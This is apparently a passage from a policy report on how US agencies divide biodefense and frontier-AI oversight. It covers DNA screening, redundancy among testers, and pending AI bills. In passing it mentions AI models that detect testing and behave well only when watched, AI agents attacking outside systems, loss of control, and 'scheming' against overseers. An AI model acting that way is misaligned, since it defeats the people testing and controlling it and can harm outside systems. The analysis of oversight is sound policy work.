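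The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that the country had no broad biodefense strategy covering everyone involved. In October 2015 the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a private commission led by former senator Joe Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge, recommended putting the vice president in charge, creating a White House council, and unifying the biodefense budget. Department heads cannot give each other orders, but they would find it hard to ignore a vice president who had the president's support. However, a vice president has no legal power over departments, so the arrangement works only as long as the president backs it.

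Congress required a national biodefense strategy in 2016, and President Trump released one in September 2018. He made the secretary of health and human services the lead and the chair of the eight-agency steering committee. The secretary could call meetings but had no power to redirect other departments' money. The national security adviser coordinated policy.

Four months earlier John Bolton, then national security adviser, had closed the National Security Council's directorate for global health security and biodefense, which the Obama administration had created after the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Its head left, and other staff moved to different parts of the council. Defenders of the change said it merged overlapping offices and kept the expertise. They had a point, since council staff raised the alarm about the new coronavirus in January 2020. But the senior director then responsible for biodefense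 also handled weapons proliferation.

### GAO's warning and the Covid-19 response

GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy*, published on February 19, 2020, reported that the agencies had no clear processes, roles or responsibilities for making joint decisions. For instance, they had not settled who would decide to shift resources between programs or who would enforce that decision. HHS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. GAO repeated the finding in testimony on March 11, the day the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic. The Heritage Foundation's *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy* made the same criticism.

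The pandemic was only a partial test of this finding, because GAO had studied long-term planning and spending, not command in an emergency. Still, the response had three leads in about seven weeks. HHS Secretary Alex Azar chaired the first White House task force from January 29, 2020, Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge on February 26, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over operations from HHS in mid-March. Agencies had already argued about who was in charge the year before, during an HHS exercise that simulated a flu pandemic.

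When the government flew Americans home from Wuhan in January 2020, three parts of HHS disagreed about which of them was responsible for the passengers at a California air base. GAO later found that the confusion had put passengers, staff and nearby communities at risk. All three answered to the same secretary, so putting one department in charge does not guarantee that its agencies will know which of them is responsible. Divided authority also contributed to the scramble for masks and ventilators, in which states bid against each other and against the federal government.

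Other failures had different causes:

- **Testing.** CDC's first test kits were faulty, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of February. Azar had authority over both agencies. He needed to act sooner, not to have more power.
- **Supplies.** The national stockpile had never fully replaced the masks it gave out in the 2009 flu pandemic. A coordinator might have asked for the money, but Congress and several administrations had let the shortage continue.
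- **Politics.** Trump played down the danger in public and told Americans in April that he would not wear a mask himself. No change in the departments' duties would have prevented that.
- **Unused plans.** The Obama administration had left a pandemic playbook and briefed Trump's officials on it, but they shelved it, according to SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team*.

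These problems made each other worse, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. A shortage of tests, for example, left every official guessing where the virus was. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in disease monitoring. Monitoring requires agencies to have data as well as share it. GAO's warning was right, but clearer roles would probably have fixed only a modest part of what went wrong.

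Pence's appointment gave the country something like the leader the 2015 panel had wanted. But it was a poor test of the panel's idea, because he took over during a crisis, without the standing council or unified budget the panel had recommended.

The vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, is the best evidence that departments can share a job well. HHS and the Defense Department ran it together from May 2020, with two named leaders, billions of dollars and one goal. The FDA authorized the first vaccine that December. Most biodefense work has a less definite goal and much less money. GAO later reviewed the pandemic and earlier exercises, and recommended that agencies set priorities for their exercises and routinely monitor what exercises and real incidents reveal.

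### An office that Congress created and the president left empty

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022, in the PREVENT Pandemics Act. A former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that it coordinated the federal response to bird flu and mpox, mapped the government's spending on drugs, vaccines and tests for dangerous diseases, and had more than 20 staff under Biden. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports a lower peak of 15 staff, in 2024.

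The Trump administration inherited six of the office's staff in January 2025. In March, Goodman reported for CNN that only one would remain after that week, and that it was unclear whom that person answered to. By the end of June, none were left. News reports had named the biosecurity expert Gerald Parker as the office's new director, but according to Think Global Health he worked for the National Security Council, and he resigned in July.

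The president can appoint the office's director without a Senate vote, so slow confirmation does not explain the vacancy. In early July 2026, during several outbreaks, including a very large Ebola epidemic in Congo, the administration put Sara Brenner, on loan from HHS, in charge of the office. NOTUS reported that she was its only official, although another health expert, Rachel Idowu, had returned to the National Security Council. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". The White House replied that three of its policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. That may cover the work in a narrow sense, but it restores the arrangement Congress had tried to fix, in which several bodies share the job and none has it as its main duty.

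On November 30 the administration named Brenner acting commissioner of the FDA. CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints 'MAHA mom' to top FDA post* does not mention who would run the pandemic office. KFF's periodically updated tracker, *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, lists her as the office's director. She will have little time for the office if she keeps both jobs, and it may be empty again if she leaves it.

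### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a company online and receive the DNA by mail. Some laboratories have benchtop machines and can make the DNA themselves. An AI model might help a novice plan how to build a dangerous virus, but the novice would usually still need to get the genetic material. Screening DNA orders could therefore work as a safeguard even when the model's own safeguards fail.

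The government first issued voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's 2023 order on AI led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to issue its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR in HHS, explains that researchers with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The framework remained after the order ended, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gave April 26, 2025, as the date for researchers to start complying.

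Nine days after that date, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In June, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang 2025), a research consortium's response, recommended requiring suppliers to pass an outside assessment by January 1, 2026. The science office missed its August deadline by 15 months. A former official told NOTUS that policies under the order were late because the White House staff working on them kept changing. The pandemic office, which had helped finish such policies under Biden, was empty for most of that time.

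The White House finally published a replacement on November 5, 2026. It will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describe a chain of responsibilities:

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the policy | The White House |
| Setting technical standards and verifying the screening services | NIST |
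| Publishing the list of approved suppliers | HHS, with the Agriculture Department |
| Checking customers and screening every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) | Suppliers and the screening services they use |
| Receiving reports of flagged orders | Federal authorities such as the FBI |
| Penalizing violations | Agencies that fund research; fraud law also applies |

This division is sensible. NIST can test screening services without having to punish anyone, whereas under the 2024 framework suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance. The funding agencies can impose a penalty that universities fear, because a violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution.

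The new policy still has serious gaps. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a future president can change it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by *Science*, relays other criticisms. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could avoid screening by ordering pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines and only in the United States. Drew Endy of Stanford was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. NIST's work under the policy depends on available funding, as does its AI testing.

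The gap in foreign screening may shrink without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to American customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes a similar argument for a rule covering the whole market. Under the current policy, suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover those suppliers too. Bills in both chambers have bipartisan support but will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

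### What carries over to AI

A law creating an AI office would stop a president from legally abolishing it by memorandum, but it would not ensure that anyone worked there. Trump let the pandemic office empty while keeping the national cyber director's office, which was also created by statute. The statute made the pandemic office easy to revive, since he could appoint Brenner without going to Congress. Congress could make neglect of an AI office harder to hide by requiring regular reports from it and giving it its own funding. GAO says that lasting leadership in biodefense needs time, responsibility, authority and resources.

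Biodefense expertise has disappeared most easily from the White House, where staff usually leave when the president does and many are on loan from departments that can call them back. Scientists at NIST or CDC are more likely to stay, although both agencies can lose people to budget cuts. The reported plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House would put scarce expertise where it may be harder to keep.

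Like the 2018 biodefense committee, the TRAINS Taskforce brings agencies together under one chair without a clear public rule for settling their disagreements. GAO asked in 2020 who would make joint biodefense decisions and who would enforce them. Officials could ask the same about the taskforce before an emergency, and run an inexpensive exercise to find out. They could simulate a case in which a model about to be released had given a tester useful help with a pathogen, and see whether CAISI, HHS and the Energy Department agreed on who should call the developer.

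Trump discarded the 2024 DNA screening framework before its replacement was ready, so laboratories and suppliers spent 18 months unsure which standard would apply, even though both administrations wanted screening. He could have avoided this by keeping the framework in force until the new policy replaced it. An administration that wants to redesign the review of AI models could likewise leave the existing testing agreements in place until the new ones are signed.

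## Gaps, overlaps and turf disputes compared across the cases

A gap is a task that no agency is responsible for, an overlap is a task that several are responsible for, and a turf dispute is a disagreement over which agency is responsible. In frontier AI, the overlaps and turf disputes mostly concern hacking. The worst gaps concern stolen models and AI systems that escape human control.

### Who does what about each risk

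For each of five risks, the table covers the functions of seeing, testing, warning, stopping and responding. For stolen weights, "see" means learning of a theft, "test" means checking a developer's security, and "stop" means preventing the theft.

"Duty" means a statute or presidential directive assigns the job to an agency that can do it without a developer's consent. "Voluntary" jobs depend on the developer's cooperation, and "informal" jobs depend on an agency choosing to do them. "Contested" means people dispute who has the power or whether it exists. "Empty" means no published text gives the job to a federal agency.

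| Risk | See | Test | Warn | Stop | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Voluntary: the June 2026 review and CAISI's agreements | Voluntary: NSA, CAISI and others | Duty: Treasury and CISA | Contested: Commerce | Duty: FBI, CISA and the intelligence director |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Voluntary: CAISI's agreements | Voluntary: CAISI, unclassified only | Informal: CAISI | Contested: Commerce | Duty: Health and Human Services and the FBI |
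| Nuclear weapons | Voluntary: work with the NNSA | Voluntary: NNSA | Informal: NNSA, to developers | Contested: Energy, Justice and Commerce | Duty: FBI and Energy |
| Theft of model weights | Voluntary: developers' own reports | Voluntary: NSA | Duty: NSA guidance | Empty | Duty: FBI |
| Loss of control, including AI research inside companies | Voluntary: developers' own reports | Informal: CAISI, with no written assignment | Empty | Empty | Duty once a model attacks an outside system; empty before then |

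Some of these marks are judgment calls. Trump ordered the NSA's director to decide which models are unusually good at hacking, but developers choose whether to submit a model, so this cell is marked voluntary. The classified annex to the June memorandum may fill some of the empty cells.

All the duties are in the columns for warning and responding. The law mostly requires officials to act once someone has found a flaw or an attack has begun, and no agency has to find out what a developer is training, test the model or stop its release.

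Several agencies share the work in the top row. The Congressional Research Service lists both CISA and the national cyber director under three of the June order's tasks, which are the vulnerability clearinghouse, the search for grant money and the hacking benchmark. Officials also fought in May 2026 over who would test models like Mythos, but there is no sign that any agency fought for the job of handling runaway AI. Agencies probably compete hardest for work that fits their existing missions and might bring them money or influence.

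Three of the cells under "stop" are contested because the powers were created for other purposes and courts have not settled whether they cover a hosted AI model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), a model that the NSA designates is a strong candidate for export controls, which the June order does not mention. An NSA finding about hacking could therefore lead Commerce to restrict a model, although neither agency is formally responsible for deciding whether a model is safe to release. For nuclear secrets, the Energy and Justice Departments' powers under the Atomic Energy Act are also in doubt.

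### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights can defeat most of the other protections, because the thief can run the model without the developer's filters and the developer can't switch that copy off. Commerce could make Anthropic restrict a hosted model in June, but it could not have restricted a stolen copy on a foreign intelligence service's computers.

Developers don't have to follow the NSA's guidance on preventing theft of model weights or accept its help with security. The FBI can investigate a theft as a crime, but no agency appears to have general authority to make developers meet a security standard. No federal AI rule requires developers to report that their weights have been stolen, and California's SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

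In June, Wilson Sonsini expected a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, which had covered some model weights, but in November Commerce deleted the control category for those weights. The deletion matters more for ordinary transfers than for theft, because a license requirement can keep an honest company from sending weights abroad but would not stop a spy.

### AI research inside companies

Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, including for the next model. If AI becomes good enough at this work, a developer could make years of progress in months, and its staff might be unable to check much of what the models had done. That would make a loss of control more likely and leave the government less time to prepare for the other risks in the table.

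Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and uses it only for research. By June that model has helped build a stronger one, which the developer plans to sell in August. Under the June 2026 order, the developer would have a reason to show officials the second model, perhaps in July, but not the first, so the government could miss the whole period in which the research sped up.

Biden's reporting rule would have covered the training of both models if they were large enough, but it might not have covered what the first one did after training. CAISI is the agency most likely to fill this gap, since the president's 2027 budget request includes money for it to track AI progress. Its staff could ask developers how much of their research is done by AI, but developers would not have to answer.

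### Landau's case for duplication

A 1969 article by the political scientist Martin Landau, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, gives a reason not to assign everything in the table to one department. It begins with an emergency landing Landau had lived through. Something was wrong with the plane's rudder, and the pilot compensated by using other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that airliners are reliable because they are so redundant, and he thought the same principle applied to government.

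Landau borrowed the theory from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to build a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on a blog about military purchasing, quotes Landau's claim that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" produce geometric increases in reliability.

If each tester caught half of all dangerous models (an invented figure), two independent testers would together miss a quarter of them (0.5 × 0.5), and three would miss an eighth. Each added tester would cost about as much as the last and halve the number of dangerous models that get through.

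Landau also argued that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies that passage to weapons programs. If CAISI alone tested a model and wrongly passed it, the mistake might go unnoticed until an attack, whereas a conflicting result from the NSA would give someone a reason to look again.

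*The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) recommends backups only where a failure would be disastrous enough to justify them. Engineers find those places through fault analysis, which means working out how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. The paper gives the example of the Boeing 747, which has three inertial navigation systems. It also describes how Chrysler got rid of its parts inventory to save money, after which a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike.

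For frontier AI, fault analysis favors filling an empty function over adding another hacking tester, because a dangerous model is stopped only if every function in the chain works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials see 90 percent of dangerous models, three testers together catch 87.5 percent of those, and officials stop half of those caught. They would stop about 39 percent of all dangerous models. A fourth tester would raise the total to 42 percent, while stopping 80 percent of the caught models instead of 50 would raise it to 63 percent.

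### When more testers catch less

Landau's arithmetic assumes that testers work just as hard when others are testing too. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) drops that assumption. In its game-theoretic model, a political leader decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies, which may disagree with the leader about policy, choose how hard to work. Several agencies can do worse than one because each would rather leave the work to the others.

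If each of the three testers slackened and caught only 20 percent of dangers, together they would catch 48.8 percent (1 − 0.8³), slightly less than the 50 percent one diligent tester would catch. The break-even rate is about 20.6 percent, so each tester's performance would have to fall by nearly three-fifths before the three did worse than one diligent tester, though a smaller drop would still waste money.

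Ting also found that duplication is most useful when the agencies' goals differ from their leader's, and can be unnecessary if the leader can take the job away from an agency. This gives Congress more reason than the president to want two testers. The White House could remove a CAISI director after four days and halt the center's reports, so Trump has little need for the NSA as a check on CAISI. Members of Congress who distrust either agency have no remedy that quick.

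Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, raised similar doubts about hiring more guards for nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He worried about shirking, overcompensation (people who feel safer take more risks), and "common-mode" errors that defeat every backup at once. For example, a plane with four engines is less likely than one with two to lose all power, but more likely to have an engine fire that destroys it.

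In Sagan's shirking example, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a small change in this assumption gives a very different answer. If each added guard instead lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, the force never collapses. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

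| Guards | Everyone loses 15 points per added guard | Everyone loses 15 percent per added guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Nobody seems to have measured which pattern, if either, fits AI testers. Bunn noted that nuclear plants already hold mock attacks that could supply data on guards. The government could similarly give several agencies the same model with a planted weakness and compare what they find.

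Bunn also thought guards might become more effective as their numbers grew, because a few guards who expect to lose will run away. Something similar may be true of CAISI, where a few dozen people cover hacking, biology, chemistry and Chinese models. They can't specialize much, so new colleagues would probably make each of them more useful.

### Shared blind spots

Common-mode error is probably a bigger problem for AI testing than shirking. Suppose the three testers all use the same questions, which miss 30 percent of dangers. Each tester could still catch half of all dangers, as before, but together they would catch only about 68 percent instead of 87.5 percent. Adding more testers could never raise the total above 70 percent.

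American testers could easily share several blind spots. They all rely on developers for access to unreleased models and information about them. A model that detects testing may behave well in every agency's tests. The June order also calls for a single classified benchmark, so any flaws in it would affect every agency that uses it.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's problems. Common-mode error made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking aggravated this effect, but overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself. An earlier version of the paper explained that the common-mode problem came from infiltrators, who got in because managers kept hiring guards without getting better at checking them. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how often real guards betray their employers.

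The infiltration problem does have a close parallel in AI, because every agency that holds a copy of an unreleased model is another place it could be stolen from. If three agencies each held a copy with a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 3 percent. Testers who use a model through the developer's service add much less to this risk.

### Coordinating agencies that share a field

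In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) think "redundancy" is often the wrong word, because agencies with similar jobs usually have different expertise or powers. They distinguish four ways Congress divides work among agencies, and each has a rough counterpart in frontier AI.

| Arrangement | Freeman and Rossi's example | Counterpart in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
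| Agencies have the same function | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law | The NSA and CAISI both test models for hacking ability |
| Agencies have neighboring parts of one function | The Agriculture Department regulates meat and poultry, and the Food and Drug Administration most other food | The NNSA tests for nuclear risk, and CAISI for biological and chemical risk |
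| Agencies have different missions that affect each other | Border police work on land that conservation agencies manage | The Pentagon excludes a supplier whose models other agencies test |
| Agencies need each other's approval | Several agencies must approve a power line on federal land | Several departments review an export license, though Commerce can often overrule the others |

Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies solves much. Congress merged more than forty agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, yet disputes over drug investigations continued. The Government Accountability Office found that the overlap could endanger officers. Merging agencies is also politically difficult, because congressional committees do not want to lose control of the agencies they oversee.

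That last obstacle is smaller for frontier AI. Presidents created most of the assignments in the table by order, so a president can also move them by order, as Trump did when he gave the NSA its new role. But an order cannot move the underlying statutory powers or most of the money.

When agencies stay separate, the effect of consultation depends largely on how hard it is for one agency to ignore another's advice. Freeman and Rossi describe a strong form of consultation under the Endangered Species Act. An agency planning a major project must consult the government's wildlife agencies, and it risks penalties and defeat in court if it disregards their advice. The NSA's director must consult CISA and White House advisers before designating a model, but could apparently ignore their advice without legal consequences.

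Some functions should stay in separate agencies. Freeman and Rossi point to workplace safety, where one agency writes and enforces the rules and a separate commission hears employers' challenges. Under the June order, the NSA's director helps set the threshold for covered models and then decides which models cross it. The order also gives developers no way to appeal, and better coordination would not fix either problem.

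### Where overlap added a check

Of these cases, the screening of synthetic DNA orders comes closest to Landau's airliner. A screener checks the customer and the genetic sequence, while an AI developer's filters check a conversation, so a trick that gets past the filters will not usually get past the screener. The two safeguards fail for different reasons, as redundancy requires. However, Congress has not extended this screening to private laboratories.

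Britain's AI Security Institute is another useful second tester. OpenAI and Anthropic credit it with finding vulnerabilities in their models. It answers to different officials than CAISI does, so political pressure in Washington is less likely to affect both.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers judged the safeguards on Fable 5 to be very strong in June 2026, while Commerce's leaders were treating the model as an emergency. Landau hoped for second opinions of this kind, but this one seems to have had little effect on the decision, because no official had to respond to it.

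Rivalry between agencies also helps Congress and the public learn what they are doing. Freeman and Rossi discuss the idea that overlapping agencies act as "fire alarms" for Congress, since each has a reason to report the other's mistakes. Much of what the public knows about the May turf dispute came from leaks by officials unhappy with how it was going. Leaks are an unreliable form of oversight, but a single agency with no rivals would probably have leaked less.

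### Where agencies contradicted each other

The clearest contradictions concern Anthropic. The Pentagon excluded the company while the NSA used its Mythos model. Commerce restricted Fable 5 even though CAISI's researchers apparently trusted the model's safeguards.

Each contradiction arose inside a single department, since the NSA belongs to the Defense Department and CAISI belongs to Commerce. The contradictions are therefore weaker arguments for putting one department in charge than they appear. Both fit Freeman and Rossi's warning that merging agencies can turn a dispute between them into a dispute within one agency. In biodefense, three parts of the health department similarly quarreled over travelers from Wuhan.

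Trump's ban on Anthropic caused trouble across departments because it was a single order applied too broadly. The NNSA stopped work that used the company's models. More central control might have made the trouble worse, because no agency could then have continued on its own.

### Where authority or money was missing

One way to judge whether dividing responsibility caused a failure is to imagine that a single department had held all the government's existing powers and money. OpenAI would still have had no federal duty to report that its agents were attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. CAISI's tests would still have depended on voluntary agreements, and its regular budget would still have been $10 million unless the new department's leaders chose to move money. Even with a clear job and a statute behind it, the White House pandemic office could do nothing while it had no staff.

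SolarWinds is the strongest case against dividing responsibility among agencies, because the Justice Department's early clue never reached the NSA, which might have recognized it as the work of Russian spies. A single cybersecurity agency might have gotten the clue to someone who understood it. But two leading private security companies examined the same evidence and did not understand it, so the gain from merging agencies is far from certain.

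The Covid-19 response was similarly mixed. Divided authority worsened the supply shortage, but the testing failures happened under a single secretary.

The cases suggest that missing authority and money did more harm than duplication. This judgment rests on a small number of events and could be biased, because missing authority is easy to identify afterward, while agencies rarely record work they left undone because they assumed someone else was doing it.

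## Proposals to redraw the responsibilities

Lawmakers, AI executives and policy analysts have proposed strengthening Commerce's testing center, giving the Energy Department the lead, creating a new body, or keeping the present agencies under a coordinator. A useful comparison is what each design would have changed on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He acted after a report from Amazon, used a contested export power, and left Anthropic no clear way to appeal except a lawsuit.

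### The bills after the November elections

None of the bills described here had become law by early December. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting past Election Day. There is no sign that any of these bills has had a floor vote since.

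Bills that have not passed will expire in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and will take control in January. They will still need 60 Senate votes to pass most legislation, and either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

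Senator Maria Cantwell may gain the most influence. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and therefore its likely next chair. In October she released principles for AI regulation that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

Other senators were already negotiating a broader bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. It may be the bipartisan bill that Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators to introduce in September.

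### A stronger center inside Commerce

The case for Commerce is that its testing center, CAISI, already examines the leading developers' models. The commerce secretary also oversees the export-control bureau, so one official could act on the center's findings.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the center a statutory basis and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorize $20 million a year, enough for about 57 technical staff at the Institute for Progress's assumed cost of $350,000 each. The center could hire up to 15 specialists at salaries as high as the vice president's. Its director would take part in any White House interagency process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council.

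The $20 million is twice the center's regular appropriation but less than the $27 million the president requested for 2027. Transformer reports that some lawmakers wanted more when the House Science Committee took up the bill in June, but a procedural rule limited them to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The main objection is that the center would remain easy to ignore. Testing would stay voluntary, publication would be optional, and the bill rules out any new enforcement power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the center could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". Supporters can reply that a secure legal basis would help it recruit people and survive a hostile administration, but the whole section would expire after five years.

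Had the bill been law on June 12, CAISI's director would have had a stronger claim to be heard, but Lutnick could still have sent the same letter. If a developer gives the center information, one clause forbids any government from using it to regulate the developer's related activities. Read broadly, this clause could have left Lutnick with worse evidence by stopping him from relying on CAISI's tests while leaving him free to rely on Amazon's report.

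The bill also allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study whether to make the center a separate agency within Commerce or move it elsewhere in the department. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to Energy, Defense or State, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and move it out of NIST while keeping it in Commerce. CAISI would license outside auditors. Developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

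Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to back the draft, according to LawAI. The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, which drew strong opposition (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Transformer judged that this provision left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

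### The FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders

In July the same two sponsors introduced part of their framework as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). LegiScan (2026) lists the bill's referral to two committees on July 23 and no later action.

The bill would fill several of the gaps in federal law. Developers would have to report stolen model weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

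The bill would require the biggest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safeguards at least every six months. Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science advances, whereas a method written into law would stay fixed. Verifiers might be lenient with the companies that hire them. To discourage this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a license, but it also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless they committed willful misconduct.

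The commerce secretary could order a model suspended or restricted if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release, and could apply to particular users or purposes. Such an order would suit a model acting outside its developer's control much better than an export restriction does.

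If Lutnick had used this power on June 12, he could have issued a provisional order the same day. He would have had to state the order's basis and the conditions for lifting it. He would also have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too urgent for that.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date in the June case |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce sends the order to Congress | 3 days | June 15 |
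| Anthropic applies for a hearing | 10 days | June 22 |
| Commerce rules after the hearing | 30 days from the application | July 22 |
| The provisional order lapses | 45 days | July 27 |
| A final order issued on July 27 lapses, unless renewed | 90 days | October 25 |

Under the bill, Commerce would have had to show Anthropic its evidence and prove its case at the hearing, so Anthropic would have received better reasons for the order. But the actual restrictions ended on June 30, when Anthropic might still have been waiting for that hearing. Anthropic could also have asked for the order to be rescinded and received an answer within 14 days, but Lutnick himself would have decided the request. The bill would also have delayed Anthropic's access to a judge, because no court could have reviewed the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims.

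Amazon's finding might not have met the legal standard, because it produced only one working exploit. Anthropic's best defense was that weaker AI models could find the same flaws, but the bill's exclusion for information publicly accessible elsewhere does not apply if the only other source is another AI model of the same general kind. Anthropic could still have argued that the definition requires assistance that is "not publicly available", and that help from several public models is publicly available.

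Another clause would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It could also cover informal pressure, like the request to delay GPT-5.6, because it applies to any action with the purpose or effect of limiting a model. Officials could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason for a restriction. In his letter, Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could argue that such a concern is an ordinary export matter.

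The bill's weakest part is the office that would run it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security in a single line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write the main rules, but the bill provides no funding or special hiring power and never mentions CAISI. Congress could fix this by restoring language from the earlier draft.

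The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier-AI transparency, audits and incident reports. The published text does not delay this ban, but it would give large developers up to a year to adopt their federal safety frameworks. Some state duties could therefore lapse before their federal replacements began.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a similar emergency power (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, the two departments could end up in court over which had the power.

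### Energy as the mandatory tester

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test every advanced model. In their September 2025 announcement, they argued that AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025)). A year later, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, the senators wrote that industry-led evaluations "are not enough" and pressed congressional leaders for a vote.

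The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a classified testing program. Developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

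The bill doesn't name the national laboratories, but the program would almost certainly depend on their cleared experts and classified computers. The bill would also give a department a written duty to test for loss of control and for "scheming", or deceiving the people in charge. No published assignment now includes that duty. The bill's definition of loss of control is very broad and includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could describe an ordinary software failure.

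When the senators introduced the bill, the White House warned that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The bill's text gives the senators a good answer, because it sets no score that a model must reach. A developer that cooperated could apparently release its model whatever the tests found. That lightens the burden on developers but also means the program could not stop a dangerous release.

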